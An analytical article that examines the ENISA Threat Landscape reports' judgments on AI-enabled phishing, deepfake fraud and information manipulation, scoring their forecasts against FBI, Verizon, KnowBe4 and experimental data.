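# What the ENISA Threat Landscape reports of 2023 and 2024 said about AI-enabled manipulation and social engineering, and what followed

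## What are the ENISA Threat Landscape reports, and how do they express a judgment?

The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) publishes the ENISA Threat Landscape (ETL), a report on cyber threats to the European Union. The ETL is the agency's flagship annual report, according to its *Cyber Threats* page. ENISA writes it mainly for policy-makers and other strategic decision-makers, but also for security specialists. The EU set up the agency in 2004 and later strengthened it through the EU Cybersecurity Act. ENISA contributes to EU cyber policy, works on security certification for digital products and helps member states prepare for attacks.

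The 2023 and 2024 editions were the first two published after ChatGPT's public release in November 2022. In both, ENISA had to judge how far attackers were using the new tools and what they would do next. To check those judgments, readers need to know what ENISA can observe and what it means by words such as "likely".

### How ENISA makes an edition

For ETL 2023, ENISA (2023) listed major incidents as they appeared in open sources. It used the list to decide which threats got a chapter and to produce many of the statistics. ENISA staff and outside experts then reviewed published press articles, expert opinion, intelligence reports, incident analyses and security research. The agency also interviewed members of its expert working group on threat landscapes, according to ENISA's press release for that edition, *EU Elections at Risk with Rise of AI-Enabled Information Manipulation*. That group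 and a network of national liaison officers validated the result. ENISA (2024) used much the same method for ETL 2024, but the agency's Advisory Group replaced the working group as reviewer.

An ETL therefore relies largely on other people's reporting, and its footnotes cite security vendors, news sites and research blogs. This limits what it can show about attackers' use of AI. In ETL 2024, ENISA could not attribute a significant majority of the events it collected to a specific attacker, and a public report that doesn't identify the attacker will seldom show whether they used a chatbot to write an email.

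ENISA's chapter on information manipulation uses separate data from the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, which also contributes to the chapter. In *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025) report that every incident in that edition's EEAS sample had suspected links to Russian operations, and that the sample reflects the EEAS's own priorities. They warn readers not to draw conclusions from it about general trends.

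### The kinds of attack

Social engineering means tricking people into giving access, information or money. ETL 2024 describes a case that targeted XZ Utils, a free set of data-compression tools. Nothing in ENISA's description involves AI. Someone opened an account in 2021 and began contributing code in 2022. Other accounts, apparently connected, accused the project's maintainer of blocking progress and pressed him to hand over control. The newcomer took over as primary contact, and in March 2024 a backdoor appeared in the code that would have let an intruder run commands on other people's machines. A software engineer found it while investigating spikes in processor use.

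Most social engineering is much quicker than that. Phishing uses fraudulent messages, such as a text that links to a copy of a bank's login page. Boutemeur and colleagues describe Darcula, a service that automates such copies and has impersonated more than 200 organisations. Spear phishing targets a chosen person, such as a journalist who receives an invitation to a conference on exactly her subject. Vishing uses voice, as when a caller claims to be from the IT help desk and asks for a login code. In business email compromise (BEC), the attacker poses as a colleague or supplier, usually to redirect a payment. A typical message announces the supplier's "new bank account" shortly before an invoice is due.

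These categories change between publications. The phishing share in ETL 2025 includes vishing, malicious spam and malicious advertising, so it covers more than fraudulent emails.

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text and code. Their obvious use in manipulation and social engineering is to write the messages. A deepfake is audio, image or video made or altered by AI to show something that did not happen, such as a finance director's cloned voice ordering a transfer. A cheap fake is misleading media made without AI, such as real footage of a politician's speech slowed down so that the speaker sounds drunk.

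Foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) is the EU's term for intentional, coordinated and manipulative activity that threatens values, procedures and political processes. Most of it is not illegal. For example, a set of fake local news sites run from abroad might all push the same invented story in the week before a vote. Despite the word "foreign", ENISA studies the behaviour whatever its origin. Some of the operators are state-nexus actors, ENISA's term for groups linked to a government. ETL 2025 narrows that term to groups with alleged direct ties to a state, and uses "state-aligned" for groups whose aims merely match a state's interests.

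Fraud and political manipulation can use the same tools, such as a cloned voice, but they leave different evidence. A company that has lost money to fraud knows it and may go to the police or its insurer. A voter who has believed a false story usually has nothing to report, so knowledge of FIMI depends on the people who go looking for it.

### What ENISA reports and what it assesses

In both ETL 2023 and ETL 2024, ENISA states that it separates what its sources have reported from what it assesses itself, and that its assessments include words expressing an estimate of likelihood. In the XZ Utils case, the dates and the behaviour of the accounts come from outside sources, while ENISA itself infers that the planning and duration "suggest the involvement of a well-resourced actor". Boutemeur and colleagues attach the word "reportedly" to a figure of more than 80% for AI-supported phishing, which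 indicates that the number is someone else's claim and not an ENISA count.

For the probability words, a footnote in both editions leads to the estimative language of MISP, an open-source platform on which security teams exchange threat data. Dulaunoy (2017), in *Automation and Estimative Language in Information Exchange*, explains the purpose from inside the MISP project. An analyst can attach a standard judgment to a piece of data, and software as well as people can then act on it. The scale itself comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203, an analytic standard of the US intelligence agencies. The change to MISP's files that introduced it, *Estimative language from Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) added*, gives seven steps:

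| Term | Equivalent | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

If ENISA uses "likely" as the scale defines it, between a fifth and nearly half of the things it calls likely should fail to happen, so one failure proves very little. A fair test needs a good number of judgments, each about something that either does or does not occur by a certain date. Under the directive's text in the MISP file, as well as giving a probability word, analysts should explain the basis for their uncertainty and, where appropriate, name the indicators that would change it.

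ENISA does not keep to the seven steps. Boutemeur and colleagues use "highly likely" when discussing the errors that remain in their own dataset and why criminals attack third-party suppliers. The taxonomy includes "very likely" and "highly probable", but not "highly likely". The Center for Internet Security's *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques*, a guide to the same US scale, notes that "high" often stands in for "very". On that reading, "highly likely" would mean 80–95%.

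FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, recommends NATO's terms instead. Its *Communicating Uncertainties in CTI Reporting* puts "likely" higher, at 60–90%, with "highly likely" as the next step up. FIRST adds that its percentages show how the terms relate to one another and are not quantitative probabilities. ETL 2025 refers readers to a probability matrix in the appendix, though the table of contents doesn't list the matrix separately.

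Sentences about the future that carry no probability word are a much bigger problem than the ambiguity of "highly likely". In ETL 2023, ENISA writes that threat actors "will continue to target employees with elevated privileges". Taken literally, that is certainty, which is above the top of the scale. In the outlook paragraph of the ETL 2026 summary, ENISA (2026) calls several current trends "likely to persist", writes that organisations "will continue facing" a combination of threats, and adds that cybercrime "is expected to remain" a major source of disruption. Of these three phrases, only "likely to persist" has a probability range attached. Other phrases, such as "cause for concern", which ENISA applied to AI-enabled manipulation in 2023, express a worry that no later event could show to be wrong.

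### Periods, dates and incident totals

Four editions are relevant to AI. The first three each cover July to June, while the newest, ETL 2026, which ENISA published on 22 September 2026, covers the calendar year 2025.

| Edition | Reporting period | Published | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETL 2023 | July 2022 to June 2023 | 19 October 2023 | About 2,580, plus 220 aimed at two or more member states |
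| ETL 2024 | July 2023 to June 2024 | September 2024 | 11,079, including 322 aimed at two or more member states |
| ETL 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 | 1 October 2025 | 4,875 |
| ETL 2026 | January to December 2025 | 22 September 2026 | Percentages in the executive summary |

The figures in the last column almost quadruple in a year and then fall by more than half, but they do not support the conclusion that attacks on the EU rose or fell by that much.

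The 2023 and 2024 totals probably do not cover the same territory, although ENISA gives both under the heading of EU threats. ENISA's slides on ETL 2024 split that edition's incidents into 2,239 global and 2,360 EU cases for the second half of 2023, and 2,491 global and 2,945 EU cases for the first half of 2024. In the ETL's charts, "global" means outside the EU. The four numbers add up to 10,035, of which 5,305 are EU cases. About a thousand of the edition's 11,079 incidents remain unexplained, but the split suggests that the total includes many incidents outside the EU.

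ENISA also changed how it collects data. In ETL 2023, ENISA expected to observe more incidents in future simply because its intelligence capabilities were improving. ETL 2025 followed an updated method, published in August 2025. Boutemeur and colleagues added anonymised information from member states and from the agency's partnership programme to the open sources, and curated the dataset thoroughly "to avoid inflating the threat". According to ENISA's press release, *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape*, ETL 2026 draws on the same mix of sources. For that edition, ENISA also made limited use of AI to collect and process data, and experts reviewed the output.

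ENISA warns in both ETL 2023 and ETL 2024 that publicity also distorts the counts. When the media take an interest in a type of attack, more cases become public, whether or not there are more attacks. Attackers also claim attacks that had no real effect on the victim. Boutemeur and colleagues repeat the point for ETL 2025, noting that more reporting of a threat may only reflect readers' interest.

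Even a perfect count of incidents would be of little help in assessing the role of AI, because most of what ENISA counts is something else. In ETL 2025, 76.7% of the incidents, or roughly 3,740 of 4,875, were distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. Hacktivists (politically motivated hackers) carried out most of them, generally with very little effect. ENISA put DDoS at 28% of EU threats in its press release for ETL 2023 and at 51.3% of recorded activity in ETL 2026. A few months of heavy activity by one hacktivist group can change the total more than a real change in phishing would. The counts in the last two editions also can't be added together, because both cover January to June 2025.

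The editions also lag behind events. ETL 2023 came out on 19 October 2023, but its evidence stopped at the end of June, so its newest incident was more than three months old and its oldest about fifteen. ChatGPT had been public for only seven of the twelve months the report covered. Some of the report's sources could be older still, because many of the vendor reports that ENISA reads follow the calendar year, and one issued in early 2023 describes 2022. Ransomware gangs, who lock or steal data for money, and DDoS groups often announce their attacks at once, but Boutemeur and colleagues estimate that espionage campaigns take from six months to more than four years to come to light. A spy agency's spear phishing from early 2024 might not appear in an ETL until 2028.

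The delay affects warnings as well as counts. ENISA headlined its October 2023 press release with the risk to the June 2024 European elections. ETL 2024, the first edition with any evidence on that vote, came out about three months after it. ETL 2025 came out three months after its cut-off date, and ETL 2026 almost nine months after its own. By early December 2026, the newest incidents in any ETL were eleven months old, so evidence of what attackers did with AI during 2026 has to come from other sources.

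## What did the 2023 and 2024 editions say about AI, and what changed between them?

ETL 2023 mostly described what attackers could do with AI. ETL 2024 cited attackers who had used it, including fraudsters who took more than $25 million from one company. But its account of political manipulation was calmer than the 2023 edition's. It described AI use on "a limited -albeit evolving - scale", eleven months after an ENISA press release had linked AI to a risk to the European elections.

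AI was also less prominent in ETL 2024, whose executive summary does not mention it. The executive summary of ETL 2023 includes AI among the key findings, in a sentence saying that social engineering grew and phishing is still the top attack vector.

### Fraud and phishing in ETL 2023

ETL 2023 contains two accounts of AI in crime that don't fit together well. In a short passage called "Deepfakes and AI", ENISA is fairly sceptical. It says many older techniques take much less effort and still give criminals good results, even though AI seems ideal for realistic, targeted social engineering. It adds that attackers with the resources and determination will not ignore AI, and can use it for "highly targeted and specialised (but also high cost) campaigns".

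Other parts of the edition describe cheap methods of attack that don't need a language model. Trend Micro, a security company, had found phishing services for sale from $15 a day and a ready-made kit for $40. In September 2022 an attacker broke into Uber, probably with a password bought on the dark web. Each login attempt sent the account's user an approval request, and after repeated requests the user accepted one.

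In the chapter on social engineering, by contrast, ENISA calls AI the main driver of innovation. It says it "observed" three new areas: more convincing phishing messages, deepfakes (mainly cloned voices) and AI-driven data mining. But the detailed section is titled "The potential use of AI for social engineering", and much of the evidence concerns potential rather than observed use.

ENISA relies on two security companies for what it says about phishing emails. Check Point showed in a test that ChatGPT could write them, from simple messages to spear phishing with a malicious file. Darktrace reported a 135% increase in "novel social engineering attacks" from January to February 2023, as ChatGPT spread. The messages had more text, more punctuation and longer sentences. These features are compatible with AI writing but don't prove it, and the figure comes from one company's comparison of two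 months.

Phishing was also at record levels before ChatGPT came out in the fourth quarter of 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted 1,270,883 attacks in the third quarter of that year, its highest quarterly figure up to then. Timing alone is therefore not enough to link a later rise in phishing to AI.

The evidence on voice cloning is better, because it includes real victims. An attacker can take a recording of someone from YouTube or TikTok and use it to generate new speech in that person's voice. A few seconds of audio may be enough. The US Federal Trade Commission had warned of callers posing as relatives who needed money for a broken car or a lawyer. In one case, the victim heard what sounded like their daughter crying that she had been kidnapped, followed by a ransom demand. The only business case is from 2019, when criminals imitated a chief executive's voice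 and persuaded the head of a UK company to transfer $243,000. ENISA calls this very rare for its time.

Deepfake video was less advanced. The FBI had seen people use real-time deepfakes to try to get hired and gain access to a company's personal and financial data. Most attempts failed because the tools weren't good enough. On data mining, ENISA states as fact that attackers use AI to pick targets and decide how best to approach them, but it gives no example.

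Based on this material, ENISA expected three developments in crime: "more targeted social engineering attacks using AI-based technology in the future", "a spike" in voice-cloning attacks like the 2019 one, and real-time deepfake tools that would soon be good enough for criminal use.

A company could not tell from the two accounts which employees to protect. If AI attacks are expensive, only a few people, such as the finance director, are worth attacking. But if attackers can write tailored emails "at speed and scale", as the social engineering chapter suggests, every employee is a target. The accounts probably differ partly because convincing live video was hard to produce in 2023, while fluent text was nearly free. But the "high cost" passage covers both language models and deepfakes without separating their costs.

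Both accounts cite the same March 2023 warning from Europol, the EU's police agency, that ChatGPT could be misused for phishing, information manipulation and cybercrime. The warning was reasonable, but it adds no incidents to the evidence.

### Political manipulation and the 2023 headline

The 2023 edition had even less evidence on manipulation. In its list of key trends, ENISA writes that cheap fakes and AI-enabled manipulation continue "to be a cause for concern" because the debate about AI had heated up, among professionals and more widely. That is weak evidence that anyone is using the technology this way. Another entry, on the "surge in AI chatbots", describes how public adoption of ChatGPT, Bing and Bard is changing work and daily life.

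AI does not appear in ENISA's review of what state-nexus groups had done. Russian operators laundered their messages through local media brands, non-governmental organisations and shell companies, and state media or embassies amplified some of them. The campaigns around the war in Ukraine were high in volume and low in quality.

ENISA nevertheless gave its press release the headline *EU Elections at Risk with Rise of AI-Enabled Information Manipulation*. In the release, ENISA gives percentages for the targets of manipulation campaigns (47% individuals, 29% public administration) but no figures for the use of AI or any rise in it. In his statement, ENISA's executive director, Juhan Lepassaar, discusses secure infrastructure and the integrity of information but does not mention AI.

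The release also revises the "Deepfakes and AI" passage. It keeps the point about older techniques but drops the words "high cost". It restates Europol's warning about ChatGPT as ENISA's own advice: "We need to be alerted to the potential misuse" of chatbots.

After the release, Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA Warns of Rising AI Manipulation Ahead of Upcoming European Elections* called AI chatbots and AI-enabled manipulation "a key threat" before the 2024 votes, and attributed sentences from the release to the full edition. The law firm Akin's *EU Cybersecurity Agency Warns of Increased Cyber Risk Due to Generative AI* (2023) quoted the social engineering chapter itself, but cut the words "The trend suggests that" from the start of the sentence about attacks "at speed and scale". This makes a tentative reading of Darktrace's figure look like a finding.

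Akin also lists voice cloning among the largest threats, as a way to spread misinformation during elections, whereas ENISA discusses it in the social engineering chapter as a way to steal money. Accounts of the report had started to mix fraud with political manipulation, although the evidence for fraud was much stronger.

### What ETL 2024 added

In September 2024 ENISA reported more actual use of AI. Under the heading "Artificial intelligence for the bad", it wrote that criminals used ChatGPT and similar tools to help write fraudulent messages. Researchers had found FraudGPT, a tool made for writing scam emails. ENISA also cited an attack on German organisations, described by the security company Proofpoint, in which the attackers used scripts that an LLM had probably written.

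Deepfake scams were "less frequent", though some made headlines. In the $25 million case, attackers impersonated senior executives of Arup, a multinational engineering firm. Other criminals stole facial recognition data from mobile phones and used face-swapping services to turn it into deepfakes. ENISA also reports a rise in AI-powered cryptocurrency scams on platforms such as YouTube. It gives no figures for any of these, so readers can't tell from the passage what "less frequent" is measured against or whether the "spike" mentioned in the previous edition had begun.

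Part of the passage describes criminals using the popularity of AI as bait. They tricked ChatGPT users into giving up their login details and advertised fake AI services on Facebook. The criminals may not use AI themselves, so counting these crimes as AI-enabled attacks will overstate the problem.

The 2024 edition had more and better evidence about state-nexus actors. It cites disclosures by OpenAI and Microsoft that groups linked to Russia, North Korea, Iran and China had used LLMs for scripting, help with phishing, research on software vulnerabilities and reconnaissance of targets. A company that runs a chatbot can see what an account asks it to do, which is better evidence of AI use than the style of an email. But it can only report the accounts it has caught on its own service.

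ENISA then judges that the main danger lies "not in entirely new risks" but in making existing techniques stronger, which allows the "massive distribution" of fake, targeted narratives. Its examples are two doctored recordings of election candidates. In the same edition's key trends, however, ENISA describes the scale as "limited" and some actors as merely experimenting, "seemingly to assess" how they could exploit AI. ENISA probably meant that AI made mass distribution possible but that it had seen only experiments so far, though the text does not make this distinction.

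Between the two editions, ENISA retreated only from its 2023 headline. The 2023 press release announced a "rise" of AI-enabled manipulation, which is harder to reconcile with the 2024 edition's description of experiments on a limited scale. The word "limited" does not contradict the 2023 edition's phrase "a cause for concern", because AI use can be a cause for concern at any scale.

### The judgments side by side

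| Subject | ETL 2023 | ETL 2024 | Likelihood word | What would confirm or refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written phishing | Expects "more targeted" attacks using AI | Criminals use LLMs to "co-author" scam emails | None | The AI-written share of phishing emails, measured the same way each year |
| Voice cloning and deepfake fraud | Expects "a spike" in attacks on businesses | "Less frequent", with one loss above $25 million | None | Yearly counts of confirmed cases and losses |
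| Real-time deepfake video | Not good enough yet, but "soon" | Attackers impersonated executives with deepfakes | None | A confirmed fraud in which the fake answers live |
| LLM use by state-nexus actors | Attackers with resources will not ignore AI | Groups linked to four countries use LLMs as an assistant | None | Disclosures by AI companies |
| AI-enabled manipulation | "A cause for concern" | "Limited -albeit evolving - scale" | None | For "concern", nothing; for "limited", AI's share of recorded FIMI incidents |
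| Fake news outlets run by state-nexus actors | Groups will continue to set them up | Names Paperwall, a network of such sites, as a notable campaign | "Likely" (2023) | New outlets with a credible link to a state |
| State-nexus manipulation in general | Expects campaigns to increase in volume | Groups will further expand the trend | "Almost certain" (2024) | Comparable yearly counts of campaigns |

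The 2023 and 2024 editions both break down social engineering cases by the sector attacked. The general public was the target in 30% of cases in the 2023 edition and 28% in the 2024 edition. Neither breakdown shows how many cases involved AI, so ENISA's incident data cannot confirm or refute what the editions say about AI.

### Where the likelihood words are

The two judgments in the table that include a likelihood word are not about AI. The only "likely" in "Artificial intelligence for the bad" is about how attackers had produced some scripts, so it is an inference about the past. The 2023 AI forecasts use "we anticipate" and "we expect", which are not on the scale.

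ENISA did say how likely some of its other forecasts were. ETL 2023 called it "unlikely" that state-nexus groups would use a difficult attack on computers' start-up firmware in the very near future, and "unlikely" that criminals would use infected USB sticks in widespread campaigns. ETL 2024 said that business email compromise (BEC) would "very likely" remain a pervasive threat, because it is effective and simple. ENISA does not explain why its AI forecasts lack such words. Perhaps the evidence was too new to support a probability, but ENISA could still have given a low or middling one.

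In 2023, ENISA called it "likely" that state-nexus groups would continue to set up fake news outlets, a forecast specific enough to check. The 2024 edition cites February 2024 research on Paperwall, a set of Chinese websites that posed as local news outlets and carried pro-Beijing content. That supports the forecast, although a strict check would require knowing when the operators created the sites.

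ETL 2024 does include a forecast about AI with a stated probability, in its chapter on threats against data, but the forecast comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, the Centre judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years.

Unlike ENISA's own AI forecasts, the UK forecast has a deadline, January 2026. It is still hard to score. Counting attacks isn't enough, because the forecast is about the increase that AI causes, and nobody can observe the same two years without AI. The UK agency updated its assessment in May 2025, looking ahead to 2027. It again used "almost certainly", this time to say that AI would continue to make parts of cyber intrusions more effective and efficient.

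### Scoring the "almost certain" forecast

The strongest of ENISA's own forecasts in the table comes just before the passage on AI as an assistant. After describing a sharp rise in reported misinformation and disinformation campaigns, ENISA calls it "almost certain that State-nexus actors will further expand this trend", which means a probability of 95–99% on the scale it cites.

"This trend" could mean the number of campaigns, their size, or the number reported, and someone has to decide which before the sentence can be scored. The wording favours the last, since the rise was in *reported* campaigns, but state-nexus actors do not control how much others report. The sentence also gives no date, so if campaigns declined for two years, a defender of the forecast could say that the expansion was still to come.

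A testable version might read, "Between July 2024 and June 2025, the EEAS will record more state-nexus FIMI incidents than in the previous twelve months, under the same collection rules." Boutemeur and colleagues warn that the EEAS sample is biased, so without the same collection rules, a higher count could simply mean that the EEAS had looked harder.

With a yes-or-no event, the arithmetic is easy. The Brier score, a common measure for probability forecasts, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Taking 97% as the middle of "almost certain" and 67.5% as the middle of "likely" gives these scores:

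| Forecast | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" (97%) | 0.0009 | 0.9409 |
| "Likely" (67.5%) | 0.1056 | 0.4556 |
| A coin flip (50%) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A forecaster who says "almost certain" and is wrong needs three correct forecasts at the same level of confidence before their average score is better than a coin flip's. ENISA used the phrase without naming a specific event and date, so it did not take that risk.

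Even if the forecast clearly came true, it would show little foresight, because ENISA had already reported that campaigns were increasing and predicted that they would continue to increase. Assuming that last year's trend will continue is often enough to get such a forecast right. ENISA had made nearly the same forecast the year before, but with "we expect" instead of a probability word.

If the forecast came true, that would not show anything about AI, because state-nexus actors could expand their campaigns with fakes made without AI, paid writers and copied news sites. ENISA did not apply the 95% probability to the AI passage, but a quick reader may think it did because that passage starts under a new heading immediately after the words "almost certain".

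## Did AI-assisted phishing and deepfake fraud grow as the reports expected?

Criminals' use of AI in phishing and fraud grew after 2023, but the best-known figure for it probably exaggerates the effect on victims. ETL 2025 states that by early 2025 AI-supported phishing "reportedly" made up over 80% of the social engineering seen worldwide. The FBI linked AI to only about 2% of the internet crime complaints it received that year. Both figures could be right, because the 80% is based on emails that a security product caught and the 2% on crimes that people noticed and reported.

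### Where the 80% figure comes from

The executive summary of ETL 2025 makes the claim about social engineering worldwide. The section on AI makes a more modest claim, about the share of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 that used AI "to some extent". A footnote there cites KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025), which puts the share at 82.6% for 15 September to 14 February.

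The AI section therefore reports its source fairly, but the executive summary does not. Social engineering includes phone calls and text messages, and KnowBe4's figure covers only email. "Worldwide" also overstates the data, which KnowBe4 took from phishing that Defend, its own email security product, found in its customers' mail. Customers add Defend to the filters they already have, so the sample probably leans towards emails that get past ordinary filters.

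A bigger problem is that KnowBe4 does not explain how it decided that an email had used AI. Its category, "some use of AI", could cover anything from a fully generated message to one whose spelling a chatbot had corrected. Much of the company's discussion concerns polymorphic phishing, in which attackers send many copies of an email with a small change in each, so that filters cannot match them to a known attack. KnowBe4 found AI use in 90.9% of the polymorphic emails it analysed in 2024. Yet its examples include subject lines that end in random characters, which a few lines of ordinary code can produce. If KnowBe4 treated such variation as a sign of AI, it overstated the share of emails that used AI.

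KnowBe4 appears to have made at least one mistake in the same publication. It gives 57.9% as the share of phishing emails that came from compromised accounts, and later as the increase in such emails over the previous six months.

KnowBe4 sells security training, simulated phishing and a product called Defend, and it advises readers to buy products that can detect polymorphic campaigns. Its 82.6% figure could still be right, but KnowBe4 should explain its method because it has a commercial interest.

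Other publications then repeated the figure with less caution. Security Affairs' *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report* dropped the word "reportedly". KnowBe4 itself quoted the 80% from ENISA in a blog post, *Phishing Remains the Top Initial Access Vector in Cyberattacks Across Europe*. Both ENISA's and KnowBe4's figures come from a single measurement, though someone who finds the number in both places might think that two organisations had measured it.

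### The dispute over ENISA's references

In early 2026, the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that two ENISA publications from autumn 2025 contained faulty references (summarised in heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*). Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, clicked the footnote links and found that many did not work. In one of the publications, 26 of 492 footnotes (about 5%) were wrong.

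A dead link proves little, because websites change, but one of the faulty links was more revealing. Its address, supposedly for a Microsoft page about a Russian hacker group, contained the name APT29, but Microsoft calls that group Midnight Blizzard. A language model could easily invent such an address by combining a real company's name with a common name for the group.

ENISA admitted "deficiencies" and took responsibility for them. It blamed human error and said it had let AI make "minor editorial revisions". That does not easily explain invented web addresses, unless the AI altered the footnotes while revising the text.

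heise does not name the two publications, but the months match ETL 2025 and a report on threats to public administration, which ENISA published on 1 October and 6 November 2025. The change log at the end of ETL 2025 also records that ENISA edited references in December 2025 and January 2026. George (2026), in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, notes that the revised version corrected some of the links.

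The dispute does not undermine the 80% figure. The footnote in the revised ETL 2025 leads to a real publication that contains the number, and Security Affairs repeated the claim in October, before the edits. The log doesn't list which references ENISA changed, so the original footnote may have been different. But KnowBe4 did not explain its method and ENISA summarized the claim loosely, and both would be problems even if every link had worked.

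For ETL 2026, ENISA added a disclaimer that it had used no AI-generated content and that all references were accessible at the time of publication.

### Why a high share need not mean more victims

Suppose a gang sends 100,000 phishing emails a year, all written by people, and one recipient in 1,000 loses money. That makes 100 victims. The next year, AI writes 80% of the gang's emails. The number of victims then depends on what else changes:

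| Second year, with AI writing 80% of the emails | Victims |
|---|---|
| AI emails work no better than the old ones | 100 |
| AI emails work twice as well | 180 |
| AI emails work twice as well, but better filters stop half of all emails | 90 |
| AI emails work no better, but the gang sends three times as many | 300 |

The share is 80% in every row, while the number of victims ranges from 90 to 300. Total losses also depend on how much each victim pays.

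Choosing between the rows requires knowing how many phishing emails succeed, and ENISA mostly doesn't know. Boutemeur and colleagues classify the outcome of about 73% of their phishing cases as unknown, while the other 27% led to intrusions.

The available evidence on volume does not point to a surge in phishing. KnowBe4 counted 17.3% more phishing emails in its five-month period than in the previous six months. The Anti-Phishing Working Group's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* recorded 853,244 attacks in that quarter, 4% fewer than in the quarter before and about a third fewer than in the third quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. AI could still have made each attack more effective, which these counts would not show. The group also found that business email compromise attacks seeking a wire transfer rose by 136% in one quarter, which is too short a period to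 establish a trend.

### What victims reported to the FBI

The FBI's figures come closer to measuring harm. Its report on 2025 was the first to include a section on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The FBI received 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of nearly $893 million. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* counts 1,008,597 complaints of all kinds, up from 859,532 in 2024.

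iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* gives the AI-related losses for two types of crime. The totals for those types come from a brochure by IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

| Losses reported to the FBI, 2025 | All cases | Linked to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | Nearly $21 billion | Nearly $893 million | About 4% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | About 7% |
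| Business email compromise | $3 billion | Over $30 million | About 1% |

Convincing emails and cloned voices should help criminals most in business email compromise (BEC), but BEC has the smallest AI share of the three. Total BEC losses have not jumped either. The FBI put them at about $2.8 billion for 2024.

The FBI warns that its AI figures could be too low, and they probably are. An accountant who pays a false invoice can't tell from a well-written email whether AI was used, so has no reason to mention it in the complaint. The small AI share in investment fraud could mean that most victims cannot recognise the technology, as iTnews infers, but it could also mean that most investment scams work without AI. The figures may also include some cases where AI wasn't used, for instance if people mention AI because the scam was a fake AI trading scheme.

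Even if the FBI had missed four out of five AI cases, the true share would be about 11% of complaints and a fifth of losses. That would be a serious problem, but both shares would still be far below 80%. Because 2025 is the first year with such figures, they cannot yet show how fast AI-related fraud is growing.

The average loss in cases that people linked to AI was about $40,000, compared with about $21,000 for all complaints. Investment fraud, where victims often hand over their savings, accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses and may explain much of the difference.

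### Phishing in the breach reports

Several annual reports measure how attackers get into organisations. None of the figures below isolates the effect of AI, but if AI had made phishing much more effective, phishing should account for a growing share of break-ins.

Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report ranks software flaws above social engineering as a way for attackers to get in. Attackers used software flaws in 31% of breaches, ahead of stolen passwords for the first time, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). Social engineering accounted for 16%, as Retarus' *Verizon DBIR 2026* reports. Verizon sees a large effect of AI in the exploitation of flaws, where it says the time attackers need has shrunk from months to hours.

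According to the same press release, "mobile social engineering success is up 40%". The 40% compares attacks sent to phones with attacks sent by email, though "up" suggests growth over time. Keepnet (2026), a security company that supplied some of the data, reports that the median click rate in simulated attacks was 2% on phones and 1.4% by email, a gap of 0.6 percentage points.

The EU's own institutions saw a shift away from email. CERT-EU, their cybersecurity service, writes in its *Threat Landscape Report 2025* that spear phishing by email fell from 41% to 31% of attempts to gain initial access, while voice phishing and several other techniques grew. One group used phone calls to trick employees at more than 90 organisations worldwide. In IBM's study of 602 organisations with data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, voice and text-message phishing played a part in 17% of the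 attacks, at an average cost of $5.29 million, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. Voice cloning may have contributed to these phone attacks, but a caller who claims to be from the help desk doesn't need a cloned voice if the employee has never heard the real help desk staff.

ETL 2026, which covers 2025, gives phishing a share of 77.8%, against about 60% in ETL 2025, but the difference is not evidence of growth. The 60% is a share of all the ways attackers got in, while the 77.8% seems to be a share of social engineering alone. The same summary gives 60.4% for the exploitation of vulnerabilities, and the two shares in the summary add up to far more than 100%. ENISA also describes the "continued integration" of AI into malicious activity by criminals, state-nexus groups and manipulation campaigns, but the summary does not repeat the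 80% figure or give a newer one.

Europol's yearly assessment of organised cybercrime, *IOCTA 2026* (2026), has a separate section on "Automation and AI" among the things that make cybercrime easier, alongside the dark web, criminal hosting services and cryptocurrencies. Europol also describes the threat from online fraud as becoming "faster and more concealed". This judgment is about the direction of change, so it can't be compared with a percentage.

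By November 2026, ENISA's public warnings had also shifted to the speed of attacks. Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) links the agency's warning to shrinking exploitation times, which Verizon also describes. Boutemeur and colleagues had written of industrialisation a year earlier, but they meant phishing services that criminals can rent, which work with or without AI.

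### Experiments with AI-written phishing

Incident data rarely reveal whether AI wrote a message, but in an experiment the researchers know. In 2024 Heiding and colleagues tested AI-written spear phishing on 101 volunteers, in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They measured how many people clicked on a link under four conditions:

| Emails | Click rate |
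|---|---|
| Generic phishing emails | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI alone | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human help | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, a result of 54% has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points, so the study is too small to show whether AI or the experts did better. The gap between 12% and 54% does not measure AI's persuasiveness either, because the experts achieved the same result by hand. AI did reduce the labour, since the researchers' tool looked up each person online and wrote the email by itself. The researchers estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the list of targets is long.

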